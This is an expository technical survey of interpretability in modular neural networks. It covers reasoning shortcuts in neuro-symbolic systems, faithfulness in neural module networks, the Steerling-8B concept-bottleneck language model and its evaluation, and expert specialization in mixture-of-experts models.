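Suppose an image shows two handwritten bits, c₁ and c₂, and the answer is c₁ XOR c₂, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. A recognition module that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gives these results:

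| True bits | Bits the module reports | Correct answer | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every answer is right and every concept is wrong. The answers contain no error that training could correct, and more images would not help, because the table already covers every possible case. This is a reasoning shortcut: a solution that gets the final answers right while the intermediate concepts have the wrong meaning. (In leakage, a concept can keep its meaning while its value carries something extra.)

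*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a more worrying example. A self-driving car must stop for pedestrians and red lights. If its recognition module mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops whenever it should. But if engineers reuse the module in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance treats pedestrians as red lights and drives on while they are in the road.

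Shortcuts also undermine formal verification. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is on. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that the meaning of the terms in such a proof depends on a trained module. If the "pedestrian" concept actually represents red lights, the proof is valid but doesn't show that the car stops for pedestrians.

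### When the answers determine the concepts

The 2023 paper defines reasoning shortcuts for models that predict concepts C from an input X. A model's distribution p(C | X) is a shortcut if it fits the training answers as well as any distribution the model can produce, but differs from p*(G | X), the distribution of the true concepts G. This excludes models that are merely undertrained, since their fit could still improve.

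Two assumptions make it possible to count shortcuts: each image has only one correct set of concepts, and the concepts determine the answer. Write β for the rule that turns concepts into answers, and α for a map from the true concepts to the ones the module reports. The number of shortcuts is then

Σ_α 1[ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data ] − 1

The sum counts the maps that give the right answer for every combination of concepts in the training data, and subtracting 1 removes the intended map. In the XOR task, a module that processes both bits together can map each of the four bit combinations to either of the two combinations with the same XOR. There are therefore 2⁴ = 16 such maps, and 15 are shortcuts. If the module must process each bit separately, the only remaining shortcut is to invert both bits.

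The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective and the module's architecture, and changing any of these can reduce it. Changing the rule alone can be enough to eliminate shortcuts. If the answer were 2c₁ + c₂, each combination of concepts would have its own answer, so no shortcut could exist. The driving rule, by contrast, gives the same answer, "stop", for seven of the eight combinations of its three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian).

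Using the same module to read each object separately also helps. In a system that adds two handwritten digits, a module that reads both digits at once can report any pair with the right sum, such as 4 and 4 for a 3 and a 5. A shared module that reads one digit at a time can't do this, because it must also get pairs of equal digits right. Two 3s have to make 6, so it must read a 3 as 3. Wang and colleagues, whose result the 2025 overview explains, turned this into a general test. If different pairs of equal concepts always give different answers, a shared module that gets all the answers right must also get the concepts right. For two concepts, the upper bound on the concept error shrinks only with the square root of the answer error, so even when the answer error is small, the bound allows a much larger concept error.

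The test fails for XOR, since the input pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same answer. It also fails if the system reports only the last digit of the sum. A shared module could then shift every digit by five, reading 0 as 5 and 7 as 2, without changing the answer, because the two shifts add up to ten.

For small sets of rules, a computer can search for such alternatives before anyone trains a model. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a program that checks whether the rules allow only the intended assignment of concepts, and another that adds constraints until they do. In one of their examples, a module has four outputs that should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rules require only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy these rules, and seven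 of them are wrong. Takemura and colleagues also prove that it isn't enough to check that no two concepts can be swapped. In the shift by five, for example, no single swap of two digits preserves the last digit of every sum, but five swaps at once do. Checking whether the rules allow only the intended assignment is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set of rules.

All this assumes that people have written the rule. In a concept bottleneck model, the second module learns it, which leaves more room for error. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. Its standard for success is that each learned concept corresponds to exactly one true concept. The first module may reorder the concepts or rename their values, provided that the second module undoes the change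 before applying the right rule. A model that fits the answers perfectly but fails this standard has a joint reasoning shortcut.

One of their tasks is to say whether the sum of two digits is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 when the model has to learn it. They also prove that if there are no deterministic joint shortcuts (those that always report the same concepts for the same true ones), every model that fits the answers perfectly has the intended concepts and rule. The proof needs the two assumptions behind the count and a third, that a model never becomes more confident in an answer by dividing its belief between concepts that imply different answers. Many popular designs meet the third assumption, but a designer still has to show that there are none of these shortcuts, and real training only approximates a perfect fit.

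### How often shortcuts appear

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether neuro-symbolic systems learn shortcuts in practice. They trained three systems on every combination of concepts and kept 30 runs of each that fit the answers almost perfectly. The table shows the share of those runs that learned a shortcut.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
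| XOR of three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, each concept read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is encouraging, but whether the remedy works depends on the task. A shared module can't invert all three bits, because that would change the answer, but it can still invert both bits in the two-bit version.

Gaps in the data can also bring shortcuts back. In another test, the three systems read each digit separately but trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. They scored 85 to 99 on answers and below 1 on concepts, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Adding concept labels alone raised only one system's concept score, to 21.5. Combining the labels with a penalty that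 spread predictions over all the digits raised the other two systems' concept scores to 88.0 and 98.6.

Training on a second task that uses the same concepts was more reliable. On a small set of digit pairs, systems that learned only to add scored about zero on concepts. When they had to give both the sum and the product, all three scored above 98. This works because a wrong set of concepts has to satisfy both rules to produce the right answers. However, a designer has to find a suitable second task and collect answers for it.

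In a test on real dashcam images, DeepProbLog chose among four driving actions using 21 intermediate concepts. It scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2.

The 2025 experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues gave similar results for models that learn both the concepts and the rule. On digit sums, a task without shortcuts, most models learned good concepts. On the odd-or-even task, the models scored 90 to 99 on answers and at most 49 on concepts. DeepProbLog, which received the correct rule, scored 43 on concepts. Several models had merged many digits into a few values, since only odd and even matter for the answer. On images of simple 3D objects, the models scored 99 on answers and 19 to 25 on concepts.

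They also tried three common remedies that need no labels. The first requires the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts, the second spreads predictions evenly over the concepts, and the third, *contrastive learning*, trains the model to give altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones. None of them, alone or combined, made the concepts more accurate, although contrastive learning reduced merging.

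Newer proposals use other sources of information. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds a preference during training, based on background knowledge about how the concepts relate. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) singles out cases in which a model satisfies a rule trivially, such as when a module never outputs "red light" and so never breaks the rule "if there is a red light, stop".

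Shortcut models also tend to be confident about their wrong concepts, so low confidence doesn't reliably flag the errors. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues recommend training several models and comparing their concepts. If two models fit the answers perfectly but disagree about the concepts, the answers don't determine the concepts, but if they agree, they may have learned the same shortcut. A method called *bears* trains 5 to 10 recognition modules to differ and averages their predictions, so that doubtful concepts get low confidence.

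### Named operations in neural module networks

Neural module networks assign each module an operation instead of a concept. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the network builds a program: find the dogs, count them, filter for the black ones, count those, and compare the two numbers. A person can read the program as an account of how the network reached its answer. However, the modules usually learn from the final answer alone, so the "find" module may not learn to find the dogs.

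*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) measured whether modules learn their intended jobs. The network sees two photographs and a sentence, and decides whether the sentence is true. For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around the objects that each module should select. The researchers then gave the network the correct program, so that any mistake came from the modules, and compared the modules' selections with the annotators' boxes. The modules could choose only from boxes proposed by an object detector, so the highest possible F1 score was 89 out of 100.

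| Version | Correct answers | Match with annotators' boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.7% | – |
| Modular, flexible counter | 71.2% | 11 |
| Modular, restricted counter | 69.6% | 28 |
| Restricted counter, "find" and "filter" pretrained | 69.6% | 36 |
| Same, without sentence context | 68.7% | 47 |

The flexible version was almost as accurate as the ordinary network, but its modules rarely selected the right objects. Its counter received visual features as well as the earlier modules' selections, so it could find and filter objects itself. The restricted counter received no visual features, so the modules named for finding and filtering had to do more of that work.

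Pretraining supplied labels for the outputs of "find" and "filter" from another dataset. Removing context from the word representations kept information meant for "filter" from reaching "find". Modern language networks represent each word in a way that depends on the whole sentence, so the representation of "car" in "red car" can also carry "red". The "find" module may then select only red cars, which leaves "filter" with nothing to do. In one example, "find llamas" selected no llamas, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and these llamas weren't eating.

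The best version still reached only 47, and scores were much lower for rare objects than for common ones, with 71 for dogs and 5 for safety pins. A module can do the job it is named for on familiar inputs and fail on unusual ones, so an average score may reassure an auditor too much.

On questions about text passages, training with output labels did not reduce accuracy. The researchers used automatically generated labels for the modules that find numbers and dates. The measured mismatch between the modules' outputs and the words annotators had marked fell from 11.2 to 6.5, while the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Modules without labels of their own improved too. In a harder test, the network trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then had to answer questions about minimums and "less than". The labels raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. In similar tests on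 images, though, the least faithful network tended to generalize best.

### Finding the right division of labor

A shortcut fits the training answers perfectly, so training has no reason to reject it. Training can also miss the right division of labor when that division would give better answers. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, demonstrated this with artificial data whose structure they knew. In the simplest task, each example contains two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and an indicator c that says which rule applies:

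y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

Each rule has its own coefficients. There are between 2 and 32 rules and the same number of modules, so ideally each rule gets its own module. The researchers trained about 20,000 networks of four kinds. The first was monolithic. The second was modular and learned to choose its modules based on the whole input, similar to the mixture-of-experts layers in language models but smaller. The third chose its modules based on the rule indicator alone. In the fourth, the researchers assigned each rule to its module by hand.

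The hand-assigned networks usually did best, especially when there were many rules. The ordinary modular networks beat the monolithic ones, but often only slightly. Some of their modules went almost unused while others handled several rules. This imbalance and the lack of specialization both got worse as the number of rules grew. Choosing modules from the indicator alone helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

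The modular networks could represent the hand-assigned solution, but training did not find it. Lack of data can't explain this, because the networks received fresh examples at every step. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings, so better settings might narrow the gap. Still, even if designers choose the right number of modules and tell the network which rule applies, they can't assume that each module will learn one rule.

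### Supervising each module's output

With labels for each module's output, an inverted bit or a "find" module that does nothing shows up as an error. Even if training doesn't use labels, an auditor can compare module outputs with a modest labeled sample and detect shortcuts that no amount of testing on final answers would reveal.

Even with labels, a sufficiently flexible module can fit the labeled combinations of concepts and still get others wrong. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that, in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for all possible combinations. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about two million. Reading objects separately reduces the number of combinations that need labels, because what a module learns about an object in one combination then carries over to others. Where examples of a concept form distinct clusters in the network's internal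 representation, a few labeled examples of each may be enough.

Many developers now get their labels cheaply from vision-language models, which can answer questions about images. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that concepts learned this way tend to be less accurate. The paper's method uses the vision-language model to judge which images are similar, then extends experts' labels to similar images. With experts labeling as little as 1% of the data, this method predicted concepts more accurately than methods that relied on the model's labels alone.

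The second module, which computes the answer from the concepts, needs supervision too. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, but left all pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one out of the training data. A model can get every training pair right by encoding odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtracting the second code from the first. This fails on the missing pairs, where the result is −1. Without concept labels, the model scored 1 out of 100 on those pairs. Full concept labels raised the score to 40, and also training the second module on true concepts and answers raised it to 97. Yet when the researchers gave the second module the true digits of the missing pairs, it scored only 69 on average, with large differences between runs.

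## Does the bottleneck survive in a large language model?

The concept bottlenecks described so far are in small networks that answer one kind of question using a short list of concepts. A language model has to write about any subject, choosing each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of about 100,000. A few dozen concepts aren't enough for that, so a general language model needs either far more concepts or a way around the bottleneck.

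Early text models avoided the problem by keeping to narrow tasks. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), by Chung-En Sun and colleagues, points out that one predecessor had to query GPT-4 several times about every text, which limited it to 250 texts. Sun's design handles large classification datasets and can also generate text, but its concepts are still specific to each task. ChatGPT supplied categories such as sport, business and technology for a collection of news stories, a list short enough for a person to read in full. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) put a concept module into a language model for proteins.

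The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a general-purpose language model with about 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs trained it from scratch with some 33,000 labeled concepts and released it in February 2026. The company's technical report from that August, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), describes how the model works and how it performed. Nearly all the published results come from the company itself.

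### How the concept module divides a score

An ordinary language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in Steerling-8B). At each position in the text, the last layer produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers that encodes the result of the network's computation at that position. An output layer then scores every token y in the vocabulary by multiplying each number in h by the matching weight in that token's list, W_y, and adding the products. A higher score makes the token more likely.

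Guide Labs inserted a concept module between the last layer and the output layer. It rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The *known* part, k̂, comes from the labeled concepts. A small network takes h as input and gives each labeled concept a value kᵢ between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned direction Kᵢ, another list of 4,096 numbers, and k̂ is the sum of all the kᵢKᵢ. The *unknown* part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 unlabeled concepts that the model learns on its own during training. The *residual*, ε, is whatever remains of h.

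Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, every token's score splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

If the token "goal" scores 8, for example, 3 might come from known concepts, 4 from unknown ones and 1 from the residual. Most of the 3 might come from the concept "soccer".

The exactness of the split is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ε is the remainder. The parts would add up to h even if k̂ and û were random. Unless somebody edits a concept, the finished model would write the same text without the module. The unknown concepts and the residual are side channels that together can carry anything the known concepts leave out.

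The module does affect training, however. Guide Labs randomly blanked out 10% of the residual during pretraining and 30% later, which pushes the network to rely on concepts. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier, stricter design that passed only k̂ + û to the output layer, with no residual.

### Thirty-three thousand labels

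Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so it built one with a pipeline called Atlas. A language model, Mistral-Small, wrote short tags for 44 million passages from websites, scientific papers, mathematics and code. Guide Labs grouped the 14 million distinct tags by similarity, discarded incoherent groups, and had Mistral-Small name the rest. After merging near-duplicates and adding a few short lists of its own, the company had 33,732 labels. About 80 of them describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and 8 concern alignment. Nearly all the others name what a passage is about, so an auditor checking whether the model is misleading a user will find few relevant labels.

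A smaller network then labeled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages. A language-model judge scored the network's labels on passages outside the network's training data. The average score was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present.

Nine annotators were shown only the most typical words for each of 100 concepts. They found a recognizable concept in 55% of cases and judged the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different names fit the words. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This is good evidence that a language model can name these groups of words as well as people can, but it doesn't show whether the values inside Steerling-8B match the names.

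### Four losses and a schedule

Guide Labs trained the main network and the concept module jointly, on four losses with equal weight:

- The *language-modeling loss* measures errors in predicting hidden tokens. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, so it learns by filling in blanks and writes in blocks of 64 tokens.
- The *concept loss* works as in smaller concept bottlenecks, except that each label applies to a whole passage, usually of 150 to 256 tokens, and doesn't specify which tokens express the concept. The loss therefore uses the probability that the concept appears at least once, 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ), where kₜ is its value at token t. Values of 0.5 at two tokens and 0 everywhere else give 0.75.
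- The *reconstruction loss* trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever is left of h after subtracting the contribution of the labeled concepts.
- The *independence loss* penalizes linear correlation between k̂ and û, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones.

Joint training makes leakage more likely, so Guide Labs used *teacher forcing* to counter it. At a random share of training steps, the module uses the labels in place of its own predictions, so in effect it is trained independently part of the time. The share started at 100% and fell to 50% during pretraining, which covered 1.2 trillion tokens. In a trial on a smaller model, letting the share fall to zero did not affect capability, but the concepts matched their names much less well, rating about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

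A model in use has no labels, so Guide Labs reduced the share of teacher forcing to zero during mid-training, which used a further 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code. By then the match was stable, and the rating ended at 3.77. Early supervision seems to have fixed the broad meaning of the concepts, but the rating doesn't measure whether they also began to carry other information once teacher forcing stopped.

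### What the scaling study measured

Guide Labs trained four families of models to measure how much performance a model loses when the module is added. The families were autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each with and without the module. Guide Labs trained each family at four compute budgets, with several model sizes at each budget. The concept list stayed the same, so the module's share of the parameters fell as the models grew, from about 89% in a model with a 10-million-parameter main network to about 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues expect it to be less than 1% in the largest models.

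That forecast depends on keeping the list of concepts at its present size, but they also hope to reach millions of concepts. Each known concept needs two vectors as long as the hidden state. At Steerling-8B's width, a million known concepts would add about 8 billion parameters, doubling the size of the model.

Madsen and colleagues describe the study as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, and the penalty for adding the module as a small, fixed offset. But the compute budgets of the runs used to fit the curves span a factor of only about 50 overall, and about 30 for the models with concepts. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs with concepts, so it tests an extrapolation of the curves.

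According to the fits, ten times more compute lowered the loss by about 13% in ordinary autoregressive models and 15% in those with concepts. For diffusion models, the figures were about 11% and 15%. Madsen and colleagues don't believe the fits' implication that models with concepts would eventually overtake the others. They attribute the steeper curve to the smallest concept models, which use most of their parameters for the concept list and so perform unusually poorly. The results show no sign that the penalty grows with scale, but they can't establish how large it would be in a much bigger model.

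The confidence intervals support the same conclusion. The estimated loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data is 2.66 for ordinary diffusion models (90% interval 1.95 to 2.84) and 1.94 for those with concepts (0.14 to 2.47). The same fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. A simpler curve predicted 2.25.

### Do the concepts improve with scale?

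Madsen and colleagues also tracked four measures of interpretability. Two are the concept loss and the independence loss, both calculated on new text. *Concept contribution* is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

*Known concept alignment* is a language-model judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a concept's name matches the tokens that its direction promotes most. The table shows the values predicted from the small models for Steerling-8B after mid-training and the values Guide Labs measured at each stage. In the last stage, instruction tuning, the model learns to answer requests.

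| Measure | Predicted | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.157 | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.870 | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

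Among the small models, with and without diffusion, all four measures improved as compute increased. Larger models did better on the two losses, while more training data mainly improved alignment. The trends were noisy, and compute alone explained 49% to 75% of the variation.

The long-run outlook is also uncertain. For diffusion models with concepts, the 90% interval for the best achievable alignment runs from about 3.8 to 5.0, so Steerling-8B could be close to the ceiling or far below it. The interval for the lowest achievable independence loss runs from 0 to about 3.7, which includes every value in the table. A second fit, which treats model size and amount of data separately, predicted an independence loss of 0.624 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 1.546, which is lower than the first fit predicted but more than twice the second fit's prediction.

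The concept loss is less impressive than it looks. In the Atlas test, a passage received about eight labels out of 33,732, so a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same average probability would score about 0.0023. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a more informative figure, a detection AUC of 96.2%. AUC is the chance that a case where the concept is present gets a higher value than one where it is absent, so guessing would give 50%. However, the test treats its labels as the truth, and another network produced most of them.

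Mistral-Small wrote the tags, named the concepts, and judged how well Steerling-8B's concepts match those names. If it gets a technical concept wrong, it could repeat the error at each step.

### How capable is the result?

After mid-training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Six open models of similar size, which each used 2 to 16 times more compute, averaged about 58%. These averages are the basis for the claim that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of its peers. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but trailed OLMo 2 7B (67.3%) by almost 16 points.

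Instruction tuning widened the gap. On a different set of six tests, the tuned version averaged 33.6%, while three of its five peers scored between 51% and 56%. The peers also differ from Steerling-8B in training data and architecture, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the concept module. Steerling-8B does show that a model with this structure can perform as well as an ordinary open model from 2023.

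### Three problems and their repairs

Removing the residual would have turned the module into a real bottleneck. Guide Labs tried this at a smaller scale, with a main network of about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test in which guessing gives 25%, accuracy leveled off at around 36% with the residual and 31% without it, a loss of nearly half the model's gain over guessing. The company kept the residual and used random blanking to limit the model's reliance on it. Concept contribution rose from 0.851 to 0.876 over mid-training and to 0.893 after instruction tuning, but information can still pass through the residual.

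In the last third of pretraining, the independence loss rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7, meaning the known and unknown concepts had come to overlap. The small trials had shown no sign of this. Guide Labs blamed two schedules that reached their hardest settings at the same time, so the model had to work from text with most tokens blanked out while getting less help from teacher forcing.

For mid-training, Guide Labs returned to a more even spread of blanks and added a penalty on overlap between the known concepts and the residual. The loss fell by 19%, to 1.546. It then rose to 2.863 during instruction tuning, which produces the version most people would use, even though the company kept the same penalties. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may behave differently in a conversation, where a question and its answer can involve different subjects, but they have not tested this.

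**Steering.** If a concept's direction is labeled correctly, adding it to the hidden state should make the model write about that concept. Guide Labs tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language-model judge gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either rating is low.

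| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the pretrained model made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but it damaged the writing. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never switched on, no matter how strong the steering was. The model's training had not included injected directions.

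Guide Labs therefore added four short phases of steering practice to mid-training, in which it injected a concept's direction at tokens that express the concept. One loss trained the module to activate the concept, and another trained the model to choose words typical of it. The combined score rose to 1.148, about the same as prompting the pretrained model to express the concept. In a separate trial that compared mid-training with and without the steering phases, the phases raised the concept rating only from 1.208 to 1.244 and the quality rating from 0.989 to 1.139, with little change in benchmark results. Most of the gain in concept expression therefore came from ordinary further training.

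### What the contribution score leaves out

The concept contribution of 0.876 counts known (labeled) and unknown concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of the model's output the known concepts explain. The score can be high even if the known concepts contribute little, because the reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce everything the labels miss.

The contribution score also adds absolute values, ignoring signs. Suppose the known concepts add 10 to a token's score, the unknown concepts subtract 10, and the residual adds 2. The concepts' contribution is then 20/22, or 0.91, even though they cancel out and leave only the residual's 2. An average contribution of 0.876 does not rule out such cancellations.

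The unknown concepts get their names after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names each one based on the tokens it promotes most. Some have a clear theme, such as British spelling or typographical errors. On a coherence score calculated from the model's internal values, unknown concepts mostly fell between 0.20 and 0.30, and known ones between 0.35 and 0.45, though a language model rated both groups as about equally crisp and useful. Researchers also study ordinary networks by naming their units once training is done, so for this part of the model an auditor still has to interpret whatever training produced.

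Even the known concepts can't be fully separate. There are 33,732 of them, but a space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so changing one concept will usually affect others. When the researchers subtracted the direction for "academic and commercial publishing", the model became more likely to write unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They now suppress only the words that a concept promotes.

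### Do the labels have causal force?

After the release, the LessWrong user simulus objected in *simulus shortform* that Guide Labs had trained the model to look interpretable. If developers train a network to produce the right labels, it may learn to produce them without using them to generate its text. The labels would then no longer be independent evidence about how the network works.

Guide Labs' best reply is an experiment in the release announcement, where removing the residual from the finished model changed results on several benchmarks only slightly. This is compatible with the damage in the earlier trial, where the model was trained without a residual from the start. The experiment shows that known and unknown concepts together carry most of the information needed for those benchmarks. Testing the labels themselves would require removing the unknown concepts too.

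The labeled concepts have causal force in a narrow sense. If someone lowers the value of "soccer" and holds everything else fixed, each token's score changes by exactly the amount the formula predicts. But the same is true of any direction, labeled or not, in any language model with a linear output layer. An auditor needs to know whether a concept leaks, meaning that it carries information its label doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept called "sports" could carry hidden information about gender while its contribution stayed numerically exact, but none of their four measures tests for this.

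The steering results don't show whether the model relies on a concept when nobody intervenes, either. Guide Labs adds the concept's direction at several layers before the module, a method that also works on ordinary models. Success shows that injecting the direction can change the text, and mid-training has already trained the model to respond to it. The company's own demonstrations have the same limit, including *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), in which it suppresses concepts behind a harmful answer.

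The outside evidence is thin and less favorable. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) overwrote Steerling-8B's predicted concept values and tested other methods on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Its main finding was that such methods could not correct the models' errors, even where the internal representations were nearly perfect. An edit can fail because the researchers chose the wrong concept, so this doesn't prove that the concepts have no effect on the answer. But it counts against the promise that users can find a faulty concept and fix the answer.

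No standard test exists to decide the issue. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) argues that researchers still lack criteria for telling a concept that a model encodes from a feature that merely correlates with it. They also have no shared benchmark for comparing designs like Steerling-8B. One partial check would be to retrain a model from a different random start and see whether its concepts behave the same way.

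As in smaller concept bottlenecks, the largest gap is in the computation before the concepts. All 32 layers of the main network run before the first concept value is computed. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24. The network may already have computed 408 by the time the module receives the hidden state. The module might then assign "multiplication" a large share of the score, which would indicate what the answer is about, but not how the network found it or whether it used a sound method. Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim the whole model is understandable. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that these designs commonly have a single concept stage near the output, and proposes layer-by-layer concept stages for models that interpret text.

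## Are the experts in a mixture-of-experts model readable modules?

While Steerling-8B adds its concepts after the last layer, a mixture-of-experts model splits up the work inside its layers. Each of these layers contains several small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. If every expert had one recognizable job, an auditor could follow a computation by noting which experts ran. But developers chose the design because it lets a model have far more parameters without more computation per token. They don't assign jobs to the experts, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one does.

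### How the layer works

In an ordinary language model, each layer has two stages. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a feed-forward network processes each position by itself. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that feed-forward network with N smaller ones and a router. For a token with hidden state x, it works as follows:

1. The router multiplies x by a table of weights to get a score for each expert, then converts the scores into probabilities p₁ to p_N that add up to 1.
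2. It selects the k experts with the highest probabilities (top-k selection).
3. Each selected expert i computes an output Eᵢ(x).
4. The layer multiplies each output by its expert's probability and adds the results to the hidden state.

Leaving out some rescaling, the new hidden state is

x + Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts

Some models also have shared experts that run on every token. OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has 64 experts in each layer and selects 8 for each token, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations per layer.

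Left alone, routers tend to send nearly everything to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss:

N · Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. If each token goes to one expert, the loss is 1 when all experts get equal use and N when one expert gets all the tokens and all the probability. The loss rewards equal use whether or not the text divides naturally into N equal parts.

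The experts, the router and the attention stages are trained jointly to predict text. Every expert reads the whole hidden state and writes back into it, and later layers read the accumulated result. Routing therefore controls which experts run, but not what they can read or write. An expert that closes brackets in mathematical formulas could also detect the document's subject and pass on information about it. The layer has no closed interface, so it doesn't meet the second requirement for checking a system part by part. It could still meet the first if each expert does one identifiable job.

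### Topics, tokens or operations

Researchers disagree about what the experts do. The OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 developers reported that texts from different fields activate different experts, which suggests that experts specialize by topic. The developers of Mixtral, another open model, found no obvious link between topic and expert, and other researchers found that routing mostly follows token types such as punctuation. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on questions from many subjects and found that a small group of experts, which they called a "standing committee", handles most of the routing in every subject.

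One layer can contain several kinds of expert. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) sorted the 128 experts of one layer into eleven groups. There were 28 experts in computing and 20 in mathematics and reasoning, but 36 were in groups that aren't subjects, such as punctuation and document structure.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialize in narrow operations. For example, an expert might close brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas, rather than handle LaTeX or mathematics in general. They also found one expert that responds to the administrative geography of Iran and another that completes rules terms from role-playing games.

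Their main experiment compared six mixture-of-experts models with six ordinary (dense) ones, using 58 concepts. Most of the concepts concern grammar, LaTeX or computer code, such as "verb", "superscript" and "loop". For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept. They then found the k neurons whose average activity differed most between the two halves and trained a simple classifier, or probe, on those neurons alone. If a probe works with one neuron, that neuron tracks the concept, whereas a concept whose probe needs 64 neurons is spread across many of them.

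Probes on experts often scored close to their best with only one neuron, while one-neuron probes on dense models did much worse. OLMoE also scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Models with sparser routing had cleaner neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8, but the two models come from different developers and differ in more than their routing.

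### What the probes leave out

For each concept, Herbst and colleagues trained probes on every expert in every layer and reported the best result. They describe this as comparing the upper limits of the two designs. But OLMoE has 1,024 experts, while OLMo-7B has 32 feed-forward networks. The best of 1,024 noisy scores will tend to be higher than the best of 32, even if the underlying quality is the same.

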